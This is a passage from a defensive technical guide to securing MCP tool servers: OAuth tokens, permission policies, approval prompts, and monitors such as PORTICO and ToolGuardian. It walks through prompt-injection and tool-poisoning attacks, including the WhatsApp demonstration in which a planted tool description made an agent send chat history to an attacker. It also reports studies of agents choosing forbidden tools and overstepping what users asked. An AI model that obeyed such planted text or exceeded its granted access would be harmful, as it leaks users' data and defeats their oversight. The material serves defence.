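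The engineer admits that these areas overlap, and the argument can understate how much a proxy helps. A proxy makes many of these flaws much harder to exploit, because an outsider who can't log in can't send malicious input to the faulty code behind it. The proxy doesn't help when the input comes from an agent it has let in that is following text planted by a stranger.

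## Access tokens and how they prove who is calling

A proxy can block callers before they reach the memory server, but the server also needs to verify callers itself. In MCP, it does this by checking an access token, a short-lived credential that the client attaches to every request. MCP's token rules follow OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard.

Three parties are involved when Ana's coding assistant searches the firm's memories. The memory server holds the data, the client inside the assistant asks for access on Ana's behalf, and the authorisation server logs Ana in and issues the token. The authorisation server can be part of the memory server, a separate service, or a proxy such as Cloudflare Access, as described in Cloudflare's *Managed OAuth for Access* (2026).

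Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a remote server that never requires a token still complies with the protocol. A remote server that does support authorisation should follow the specification, whose strict requirements then apply. Local servers should instead take credentials from the settings of the machine they run on.

### From the first request to an accepted call

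The assistant's first `tools/call` has no token, so the memory server refuses it and points to the log-in instructions:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://memory.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="memories:read memories:write"
```

The client downloads the document at that address, which lists the authorisation servers that issue tokens for the memory server. The client picks one of these servers and downloads a second document from it, which gives the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.

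The client has no reason yet to trust the server that started this chain. A hostile tool server could supply an address inside the firm's network that an outsider could not reach, and a client running on one of the firm's machines might fetch it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises such clients to block private network addresses and require encrypted connections.

Next, the client needs a client ID, which identifies the program to the authorisation server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), it should use an ID that the firm has registered in advance, if there is one. The next choice is a Client ID Metadata Document, a small file that the program's maker publishes on its own website. The file's address is the client ID:

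```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example.net/client.json",
  "client_name": "Coding Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
}
```

The last line lists where the authorisation server may send the result of a log-in, here the assistant on Ana's laptop. The authorisation server fetches the file and checks that the ID inside matches the file's address and that the return address the client asked for is on the list.

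The log-in uses a method called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE):

1. The client generates a random secret and computes its hash, from which nobody can feasibly work out the secret.
2. It opens the log-in page in Ana's browser and sends along the hash, the scopes it wants and the memory server's address.
3. Ana logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
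5. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorisation server.
6. The authorisation server hashes the secret. If the result matches the hash from step 2, it issues the token.

Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it without the secret. But PKCE doesn't help if the attacker started the log-in, because then the attacker chose the secret. This happened in the attack on automatic registration, where anyone could register a program with any return address. Metadata documents make this attack easier to block because the attacker has to publish a file on a website, and the firm can configure its authorisation server to accept client IDs only from sites it knows.

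These documents prove who controls a website, but not which program is listening on Ana's laptop. Malware there could present the coding assistant's public client ID and receive the authorisation code, while Ana sees the assistant's real name on the approval page. The authorisation server must therefore show where it will send the code, and it should add a warning when the only return address is on the user's machine.

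With the token in hand, the client repeats the original call and adds one header:

```http
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIs...
```

The host adds this header, so the model never needs to see the token. The client must send the token with every request and must not put it in the web address. The memory server must check the token every time.

Most of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues studied in real servers were failures to link these steps, such as not tying a one-time code to the client that requested it. A firm can also reduce the number of log-ins with an MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets its identity provider grant access to servers centrally, so that employees find them connected when they first log in.

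### What a token contains

Many authorisation servers issue access tokens as JSON Web Tokens, the same signed format that the proxy uses for its statement. Decoded, Ana's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example.net/client.json",
  "aud": "https://memory.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "memories:read memories:write",
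  "iat": 1796379000,
  "exp": 1796379900
}
```

The authorisation server issued it at 10:10 on 4 December 2026, and it expires at 10:25. The memory server first checks the signature, which fails if anyone has altered a field. Each field then gives it a separate reason to refuse a request:

| Field | Meaning | A request to refuse | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | The token names Ana, but it comes from an authorisation server that an attacker runs | 401 |
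| `sub` | The user | The token belongs to a contractor who may not use the memory server | 403 |
| `client_id` | The client program | Ana has logged in with a note-taking app that the firm has not approved | 403 |
| `aud` | The token audience | The token is for the repository server | 401 |
| `scope` | What the user granted | The assistant tries to delete a memory | 403 |
| `exp` | When the token expires | The assistant searches at 10:26 with the same token | 401 |

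A server returns a 401 when the caller needs a valid token and a 403 when the token is genuine but doesn't permit the call. MCP requires the audience check and a 401 for invalid or expired tokens, but the firm has to write its own rules about users and client programs, and about who may read each memory, which scopes don't settle. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

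Some authorisation servers issue random strings instead, and the memory server then has to ask the authorisation server what each one stands for.

### Why a token works at only one server

Ana's assistant connects to several tool servers and sends a token with every call. If the memory server accepted tokens meant for other servers, anyone who ran or broke into one of those servers could copy Ana's token and use it to search the firm's memories.

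The audience field prevents this. The client must name the server it wants to use, both when Ana logs in and when it collects the token, and the authorisation server writes that name into the token. The memory server must reject any token that isn't meant for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that this works only if the authorisation server supports it. Clients have to send the name even to authorisation servers that ignore it, so the firm should look at a real token from its own authorisation server before relying on the check.

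The same rule forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards its caller's token to another service. Suppose the memory server can also look things up in the firm's document store. Passing Ana's token along is the simplest way to build this, but it requires the document store to accept a token meant for the memory server. A thief who had the token could then use it directly at the document store, avoiding any limits or monitoring on the memory server. The document store might also log a request as coming from Ana's assistant when the memory server had sent it.

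*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes servers that forwarded tokens without verifying them. In one project, a mismatch in the audience field made the server reject calls it should have handled. The paper also reports that some code paths in the memory server Basic Memory had no permission check after log-in.

### Exchanging one token for another

MCP requires the memory server to use a separate token for the document store. The memory server can get one through token exchange, a standard that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define:

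1. The memory server checks Ana's token.
2. It sends the token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a token for the document store.
3. The authorisation server decides whether the memory server may act for Ana there.
4. If so, it issues a new token whose audience is the document store, preferably with only the scopes that this lookup needs.

If the memory server sends the authorisation server only Ana's token, the request made with the new token reaches the document store as if it came from Ana. This is called impersonation. If the memory server also sends a token for itself, the authorisation server can issue a token that identifies both Ana and the memory server, which is called delegation. Ana's original token can also list who may exchange it, in a field named `may_act`, according to Descope, which sells log-in software.

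Token exchange works when one authorisation server, or several that trust each other, covers both services. Ben's mail provider has no reason to trust the firm's authorisation server, so a tool server that reads his mail has to send him through a second log-in with the provider and store the resulting token. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers closely and found that 68% had a second log-in of this kind.

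### The confused deputy in OAuth

The second log-in creates a new opening for the confused deputy attack. Many mail providers have no automatic registration, so the tool server registers with the provider once and uses the same client ID for all its own callers. The provider may also leave a cookie in Ben's browser to remember that he has approved this client ID. Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can combine the two:

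1. Ben connects his mail assistant normally and approves the tool server's access to his mail.
2. The attacker registers a program with the tool server and gives it a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends Ben a link that starts a log-in for this program.
4. Ben clicks it. The mail provider finds its cookie and skips the approval page.
5. The tool server receives the provider's code, creates a code of its own and sends that to the attacker's address.
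6. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can read Ben's mail through the tool server.

Ben never sees a request to approve the attacker's program, and no language model is involved, so a defence against prompt injection would not help. The tool server can prevent the attack by showing its own approval page before it sends Ben to the provider. The page must name the program, the access it requests and the address that will receive the result. The server must record the approval for that specific program, because a general record of Ben's consent would let the attacker's program through.

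### Recording both the user and the agent

Ana's token has fields for her and the client program, but neither identifies a particular agent. If she runs two copies of the coding assistant, one for the payment code and one for the website, both may present the same client ID. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) proposes that tokens separately identify the registered program, the user who gave permission and the agent using that permission. OAuth already has a field for the agent, `act`, but McGuinness finds that existing standards don't use it consistently across token types. The document is one person's proposal to the internet's standards body and is not yet a standard.

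A token for the document store with the whole chain in it might include these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://documents.example.com",
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "memory-server",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-assistant-payments" }
  }
}
```

The memory server is calling the document store for the payments assistant, which is working for Ana. Nwodo and Garg (2026) argue in *Governance as Infrastructure* that each access decision should be based on the full chain, because a rule about what Ana may do doesn't determine whether this agent may do it for her. The token exchange standard lets the document store base its decision on Ana and the current actor, the memory server, but treats earlier actors as information only. A firm that wants a rule about the payments assistant would have to enforce it at the memory server, where the assistant is still the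 current actor.

Cloudflare argues that every agent should act under a user's identity and never have more access than that user. With a shared service account, a user may get an agent to do things the user is not allowed to do.

This suits the coding assistant, but it's less clear how it applies to the summariser, which works for both Ana and Ben while neither is present. If the summariser used Ana's token, it could not read Ben's memories. If it used both their tokens, it could read everything and might put one person's private notes in a summary for the other. If it had its own identity, it would need its own narrow permissions, and its work couldn't be logged as Ana's or Ben's. The last option probably identifies the caller most accurately, since neither Ana nor Ben asked for any particular summary.

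Even a complete chain can't show whether Ana wanted the call or planted text prompted it.

### Asking for more permission

Ana's token doesn't allow deletion. If she asks the assistant to remove an outdated test command, the memory server refuses the call and lists the scope it would need:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="memories:delete",
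  resource_metadata="https://memory.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The client adds this scope to the ones it has already requested and asks Ana for approval again. It then retries the deletion with the new token. If the call still fails after a few attempts, the client should give up. A server should list all the scopes an operation needs at once, so that Ana doesn't have to approve them one by one.

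This procedure lets a firm start every agent with very little access, but only if the server initially requires few scopes. If the first 401 response doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's published list of supported scopes. If that list is complete, agents that only search may therefore receive tokens that allow deletion and administration.

Planted text can trigger a request for more scope as easily as Ana can. The approval page shows the program's name and the requested permission, but it doesn't have to show the reason for the request. Ana might well approve a deletion scope while she is busy with something else. The resulting token would also cover later deletions, unless the firm has a separate rule for each call. The summariser runs at two in the morning, when nobody is available to approve a request, so the firm has to set its scopes in advance.

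### Stolen tokens and revocation

The word "Bearer" in the header means that whoever holds the token can use it. A thief might find Ana's token in a log or in the assistant's saved files.

Short lifetimes limit the damage a stolen access token can do. Ana doesn't have to log in every fifteen minutes, because the authorisation server can also give the client a refresh token. The client uses this longer-lived credential only to get new access tokens and never sends it to the memory server. For programs that can't keep a permanent secret, such as an app on a laptop, the authorisation server must replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief and the client both try to use the same refresh token, the authorisation server can detect the theft. But even after the July 2026 revision, MCP only recommends short-lived access tokens, so the NSA's complaint that it doesn't require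 tokens to expire still applies.

Revoking access is difficult when the memory server checks signed tokens by itself, because Ana's token keeps working until it expires, even if the firm has closed her account. The memory server could check every call with the authorisation server, but this adds a delay and stops all searches when the authorisation server is down. A token that lasts a few minutes is a reasonable compromise for most of the firm's memories, though bulk deletion may justify the extra check.

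If one broad token covers everything the assistant does, revoking it stops all of Ana's work, so an administrator who isn't sure the token was stolen may hesitate. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) adds that a tool server should fetch its credentials for other services when it needs them. A server that loads them once at start-up may keep using the old ones after the firm has changed them.

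The firm can also tie a token to a private key on Ana's laptop, with the same benefits and limits as a client certificate.

### How the rules have changed

MCP launched in 2024 without authorisation rules, so developers had to invent their own. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth. Since June 2025, the protocol has required clients to name the server they want a token for, which makes audience checks possible. Client ID Metadata Documents followed in November 2025. Dhamsania warns that servers from the first year may still follow the older rules.

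According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July 2026 revision made metadata documents the preferred replacement for automatic registration (Dynamic Client Registration). The old method still works and will stay for at least twelve months. A client must also keep the credentials it registers with each authorisation server separate. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says that none of these ideas was new to OAuth and that the revision mostly explains how they apply when one client deals with many servers.

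The new issuer check guards against mix-up attacks, which can happen when an assistant uses more than one authorisation server. Suppose Ana's assistant uses the firm's authorisation server and one that an attacker runs. The attacker gets the assistant to send a code from the firm's server to the attacker's. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the assistant sends its secret along with the code.

To prevent it, the client records which authorisation server it will use before opening the browser. The authorisation server should then include its own name, the issuer, with the one-time code. If the name is present, the client must compare it with its record and stop if they differ. If the name is missing, the client must stop if the authorisation server has advertised that it always sends one, but may otherwise proceed without the check. The protection depends on honest authorisation servers sending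 their names, which the specification only recommends. Its maintainers expect to make this mandatory in a future revision.

The July revision also removed sessions. Before that, a server could give a client a session ID, which the client sent in a header with each later request. Alexander (2026) proposed the change in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, arguing that the meaning of a session had never been settled. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while many desktop programs kept one open until the user quit. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not use the session ID in their own code, and 2.5% stored data under it.

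### State handles and planted prompts

A server that needs to keep state between calls can now issue a state handle. Suppose Ben's mail assistant has to load a batch of old customer letters into the memory server. It calls a tool named `start_import`, and the result contains the handle `imp_9f2c71`. The assistant passes this handle as an ordinary input each time it adds a letter or reads one back.

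The handle identifies the import, but it doesn't prove who is calling. It's part of the model's context, so it can end up in a saved conversation, a log or a message to a colleague. The memory server must not accept it in place of a token. Model Context Protocol recommends storing the import under both the handle and the user's ID, and taking the user's ID from the verified token. A contractor who finds `imp_9f2c71` in a shared document and sends it with a valid token of their own would get an error.

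Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, claims that a handle an attacker plants or reads through prompt injection "is a valid credential". Two months before the release, Pik (2026) made a similar argument in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces*, pointing out that the old session ID travelled in a header, where the model could not see or leak it. Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells protection for the computers that agents run on.

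Whether the claim holds depends on what the memory server checks:

| The memory server's check | What an attacker can do with Ben's handle |
|---|---|
| A valid token, and that the import belongs to the token's user | Nothing |
| A valid token only | Read or change the import, if the attacker has any valid token for the server |
| No token | Read or change the import |

Kale is therefore right about servers that skip the ownership check, and both Kale and Pik recommend adding it. But skipping it was dangerous before the revision too. Alexander cites a session manager in MCP's own Python SDK that looked up sessions by ID alone, so any logged-in user with a leaked ID could take over someone else's session. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, count the end of session hijacking as a gain and guessable handles as a new risk.

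Since the revision, attackers can use planted text to persuade an agent to reveal a handle, which they could not do with a session ID in a header. On a server without log-ins, the handle may be the only protection, and Alexander recommends making it long, random and short-lived. The headline still overstates the risk, because the access token stays in the header, where the model cannot access it. There is no good count of how many servers check who owns a handle, but Huang and colleagues found missing authorisation checks, which is cause for concern.

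An attacker might also plant a handle instead of stealing one. The attacker could use an e-mail to instruct Ben's assistant to add the letters to an import the attacker had started, and then read them there. The ownership check stops this too, because Ben's token doesn't match the import's owner. It doesn't stop planted instructions to add a false delivery address to Ben's own import, because both the token and the handle are then Ben's. The same attack worked with sessions, and the attacker didn't need the session ID because the client attached it automatically.

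## Permissions for each tool call

A valid token proves that Ana's coding assistant is calling. The proxy or the memory server must still check whether the assistant may make this particular call. The token's scopes limit what the assistant can do, but they are often coarse. A scope such as `memories:write` might cover both adding a memory and overwriting one, so the firm needs finer rules of its own.

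### Role and attribute rules

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles and gives each caller a role. If Ben adds a second mail assistant, the firm gives it the same role as the first and doesn't have to write new rules. Attribute-based access control decides from properties of the caller, the tool and the request, and from circumstances such as the time of day. Many policies mix the two. The firm's could look like this:

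```
default: refuse

coding-assistant:
  search_memories: allow
  store_memory:    allow
  update_memory:   ask Ana
  delete_memory:   ask Ana

mail-assistant:
  search_memories: allow
  store_memory:    allow

summariser:
  search_memories: allow from 02:00 to 03:00
  store_memory:    allow from 02:00 to 03:00
```

The first line means that an agent can't use a tool unless a rule permits it. The mail assistant reads e-mails from strangers, so it isn't allowed to change or delete anything the firm has already stored. The summariser doesn't need the tools for changing or deleting either, because it writes new notes and leaves the originals alone. An attribute rule limits the summariser to one hour a day, so someone who stole its token could use it only during that hour.

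Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that also blocks every call by default. Its rules can check the caller's identity, the token's scopes and the tool's inputs. AWS says they can't check other facts about the request, so the firm using the summariser would have to enforce its hours another way, perhaps by issuing a token at two that expires at three.

A firm with hundreds of tools could label each one by what it does, such as spending money or deleting things, then forbid all deletion with one rule. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model assign these labels from each tool's name, description and input schema. In simulations that banned one kind of action at a time, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan didn't test descriptions written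 to deceive the model, and concludes that the labeling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The firm has only a handful of memory tools, so a person can label those.

### Hiding tools and checking calls

A filtering proxy applies the policy twice. It does so first when the mail assistant's client sends `tools/list`, removing the forbidden tools from the reply so that the model receives only search and store. The Model Context Protocol also allows a server to filter the list itself, according to the caller's authorisation.

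The proxy checks permissions again when a `tools/call` arrives, because hiding a tool from the list doesn't disable it. The model might call `delete_memory` because a planted e-mail mentions it. An attacker with a stolen token can send any call without requesting the list.

The proxy also has more information at the second check, because a list request doesn't include the inputs of later calls, such as whether a refund is for $50 or $5,000. The AWS gateway therefore lists a tool if the policy would permit a call to it under at least some circumstances, then checks each call and its inputs against the policy. Similarly, `delete_memory` would appear in the list for Ana's assistant even though every deletion needs her approval.

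### Tool names in the request headers

To apply these rules, the proxy can read the method and the tool name from the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. Before the July 2026 revision of MCP, this information was only in the request body, where ordinary web firewalls and rate limiters couldn't use it.

But the server acts on the body. A proxy that reads only the headers could approve one call while the server carries out another:

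```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_memories

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_memory",
    "arguments": { "id": "m_4471" }
  }
}
```

To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires every server that processes the body to compare it with the headers. If they differ, the server must refuse the request with status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error. Planted text alone is unlikely to cause a mismatch, because the host writes the headers and the body from the same call. The risk comes from callers who control their own client program, such as someone with a stolen token.

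Servers on older versions of MCP might not make the comparison. A proxy that uses the headers to allow or deny tool calls should therefore also check the protocol version, and reject requests with an older or missing version.

Encoded tool names can also get past a proxy that doesn't decode them. MCP lets clients write a tool name in Base64, an encoding for characters that headers can't carry safely. If the proxy checks for forbidden names, it would miss an encoded `delete_memory`. A list of permitted names is safer because the encoded string wouldn't be on it.

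A server can also mark some inputs for clients to copy into headers. If the firm's search tool had an input called `project`, the client could send its value in the `Mcp-Param-Project` header, and the proxy could restrict an agent to one project without reading the request body. Every proxy between the client and the server can read these headers, so developers shouldn't use them for passwords or personal data.

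### Cached tool lists

Since July 2026, a server must state how long clients may reuse its tool list (`ttlMs`, in milliseconds) and who may share the copy (`cacheScope`, either "public" or "private"). Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) explains that a shared gateway may serve a public list to any user, even if the server produced it for a logged-in caller.

Suppose an administrator's agent requests the list of tools, and the memory server returns one that includes bulk deletion. If the server marks this list as public, a gateway may store it and send it to Ben's mail assistant. The assistant's model then sees a tool that the policy was supposed to hide. The gateway can also send the assistant's shorter list to the administrator's agent, leaving that agent without half its tools.

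Another reason to check permissions at call time is that the check would still refuse a bulk deletion by the mail assistant. The firm should mark any list that varies between callers as private, so that a cache can't reuse it for a caller with different authorisation. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python software development kit marks results as private by default and gives them a lifetime of zero. A longer lifetime saves requests, but an agent may keep seeing a tool after the firm has withdrawn it.

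### Telling the model what it may use

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared a filtering proxy with telling the model which tools it may use. The test used 507 tool definitions for real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics.

Uppala wrote 200 tasks designed to get an agent in one domain to use a tool from another. Fifty contain a direct request for the forbidden action, and fifty only imply it. Another fifty include a claim of special authority, such as a message to an analytics agent from a supposed chief financial officer who wants an urgent refund. The rest begin with a harmless request that leads to a forbidden one.

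Three models did every task under three conditions. In the first, they saw all the tools from both domains, 71 to 182 of them, and got no guidance. In the second, the prompt also named every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. A setting forced the models to call a tool each time. The table gives the share of tasks in which they chose a forbidden one:

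| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, permitted ones named in the prompt | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract presents the no-guidance figures as violations of explicit instructions, but the models in that condition had no such instructions. Only the middle column measures disobedience. Naming the permitted tools helped Llama a lot and Qwen only a little. On tasks that only implied the forbidden action, Qwen did slightly worse with the instructions (58%) than without them (52%). Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with it.

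Any model would have scored 0% under this design, because it had to choose from a list of permitted tools and so couldn't choose a forbidden one.

The other percentages may not apply to current agents. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are small models from 2024, and Anthropic has replaced Haiku 4.5 with stronger models. Forcing a call also took away the option of refusing. Uppala ran a second test in which the models could decline to call a tool. It had 140 ordinary requests and 100 that no permitted tool could satisfy:

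| Model | Ordinary requests completed: no guidance / named in prompt / filtered | No tool called on impossible requests: named in prompt / filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% / 60.7% / 48.6% | 35% / 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% / 77.9% / 82.1% | 13% / 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% / 19.3% / 18.6% | 99% / 99% |

Haiku almost never called a tool on the impossible requests, even when it could see forbidden tools that might have worked. Its 11.5% in the main test may therefore be due in large part to the forced choice. But Haiku completed fewer than a fifth of the ordinary requests, so it seems to have tended not to call tools on any kind of request.

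Filtering improved Llama's performance on ordinary requests and worsened Qwen's. Uppala attributes this to the different sets of tools shown to the models. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted call, and it added little delay. On a single machine, it took 1.5 milliseconds to process a typical list request and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, while a model usually takes between half a second and thirty seconds to respond.

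The case for the proxy holds even if the exact failure rates differ. An attacker can try again when a prompt works 96% of the time, and the firm can't predict how its next model will behave. But the study didn't measure the misuse of permitted tools. Ben's mail assistant is allowed to store memories, so storing the stranger's false download address wouldn't count as a violation.

### Checking the inputs

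Rules about inputs can prevent some of that misuse. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user process refunds only if they are below $500. The firm could similarly limit the length of a new memory or require each deletion to name a single memory.

Such rules work well for amounts, dates and identifiers, but are much weaker for ordinary text, which is most of what a memory server receives. Ben's question about which payments are due looks harmless, and a rule that checks only the question can't detect that the search will return Ana's salary notes. When the mail assistant stores a download address, the proxy can check that it's a valid web address, but a stranger's address can be just as valid as the hosting company's. An agent can also stay under a limit on each call and still do a lot of damage, for example by making twenty refunds of $499.

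### Asking a person

The firm's policy lets Ana decide whether to allow some tool calls. Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts show the user the inputs and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. The user can then notice private data before it is sent, but only if they read the prompts.

People who are asked to approve each tool call often approve dangerous ones. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or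 more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

An automatic check by a language model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. The check judged commands on a developer's computer, so the result is weak evidence about calls to a memory server.

Yan's participants did better than those in Anthropic's result. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The prompts were few and described each action in plain language, which may explain much of the difference. The unwanted actions were also milder, such as buying a lounge pass.

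Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the agent's requests. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. Yan assigned some people to this group later instead of at random, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that a policy made up mostly of "ask" rules gives little protection.

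Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. A host also should not treat past approvals as a sign of what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver.

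The firm should therefore save Ana's approval for rare calls with serious effects. A request to delete `m_4471` should show the text of that memory, because few people would recognise the identifier. People may also consider larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

### Permissions that end with the task

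If Ana's permission to delete an outdated test command stays active after the deletion, a planted instruction could use it an hour later.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built a monitor called PORTICO that withdraws such permissions. In the main example, a coding agent changes how a program handles timeouts:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file and its test.
2. It finds that it needs a second file and asks the monitor for access.
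3. The monitor checks a written contract for the task, which permits this file, and issues a temporary handle for it.
4. The agent edits the file through the handle.
5. The tests pass, and the monitor cancels the handle.

The model may still have the file's name, but it can't open the file again without a new grant. The monitor relies on events it can observe, such as a test result or a person's approval. It ignores any model output indicating that the model has finished or needs more time, since planted text could prompt such output.

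Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions but never withdrew them. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse an old permission to read a file, while the other version allowed them all. In another test, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes, while the other version carried them out. Like Uppala's zeros, these results mostly confirm that the mechanism works as designed.

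On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, the agent finished fewer runs under PORTICO (161 of 185) than with a fixed list of permitted tools (180). With only its starting permissions and no way to ask for more, it finished about a fifth. In a smaller test on real software projects, it completed 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 when permissions stayed active. Some contracts withdrew access too early, and sometimes the agent didn't ask for it again. Somebody also has to write a contract for each kind of task, and the study didn't measure how long that takes.

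A tool call that the task permits can still be dangerous after certain earlier calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. The agent is allowed to use both tools, and each is harmless alone, but together they can send private records to an outside service. ToolGuardian checks each call against what the task permits and what the agent has already done, and it blocks the GitHub update.

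ToolGuardian classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. Without the rules about combinations, one version still got all twelve single-call scenarios right but allowed four of the eight sequences that needed to be judged as a whole. Another version, in which a language model made the decisions, also scored 20 out of 20 with the full rules, but only 15 without explicit guidance on tasks and combinations. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score doesn't predict how ToolGuardian would handle unfamiliar attacks.

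The scenarios are also short, with a few calls in a single task, whereas the attack with the false download address spans three tasks by three agents over two weeks. A monitor that discards its record of earlier calls when a task ends would flag none of the three tasks.

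## Checking the tool servers themselves

Permission rules protect a tool server from its callers. Under zero trust, an agent also shouldn't trust a server merely because its host has connected to it. Suppose Ana finds a free server online that converts currencies and connects her coding assistant to it. That server now supplies text to the same model that reads the firm's memories and edits its repository.

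### Instructions in a tool description

The operator of a hostile server can put instructions to the agent in tool descriptions, in the descriptions of individual inputs, and in tool results. A tool's description can also mention other servers' tools, so the currency server's operator could write that the agent must use the memory server's tools differently.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, measured how often such attacks work. They ran 45 attacks against 18 models in 12 set-ups, 11 of which used a framework (a code library for building agents). In each run, a malicious server ran alongside a legitimate one, and the agent could read a folder containing a secret. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict.

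A run counted as a success if the agent made a tool call that served the attack. The secret reached the attacker's test address in only 255 of the 2,113 successes, but that figure probably understates the danger, because in about half of the successes the agent called dummy tools on the malicious server, and those tools didn't forward anything.

Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 set-ups fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. The attacks used published techniques that newer models may have been trained on, so new wording might succeed more often against them. None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it rejects duplicate tool names, which happened to block attacks that copied a legitimate tool's name.

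Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control a server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Users choose their servers, as they choose other software, but a server can change afterwards, so the firm has to add its own checks.

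### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how a bad server can misuse a good one. The researchers connected an agent to a trustworthy WhatsApp server and to an attacker's server whose only tool offered a fact of the day. The attack went as follows:

1. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool.
2. When the attacker's server started for the second time, it returned a new description of the same tool, with instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The host didn't alert the user.
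3. The user asked the agent to send a message. The agent addressed it to the attacker's number and added the chat history it had read earlier.
4. The host asked the user to approve the message. The prompt showed an unfamiliar phone number, and the chat history was out of sight unless the user scrolled right.
5. The user approved, and the WhatsApp server sent the message.

The agent never had to call the attacker's server. The NSA attributes the leak to the client's connection to both servers and to the malicious description, which changed how the client used the trusted server.

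In a second experiment, the researchers removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted text, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder to carry out, possibly because models give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. Checking servers can't prevent it, since the only server involved was not malicious.

### A register of approved servers

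The firm can start by deciding which servers its agents may use. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a list of approved servers with a documented security review of each. It also recommends an inventory with each server's version, owner and purpose. The firm's entry for the currency server might look like this:

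```json
{
  "server": "https://currency.example.net/mcp",
  "owner": "ana@example.com",
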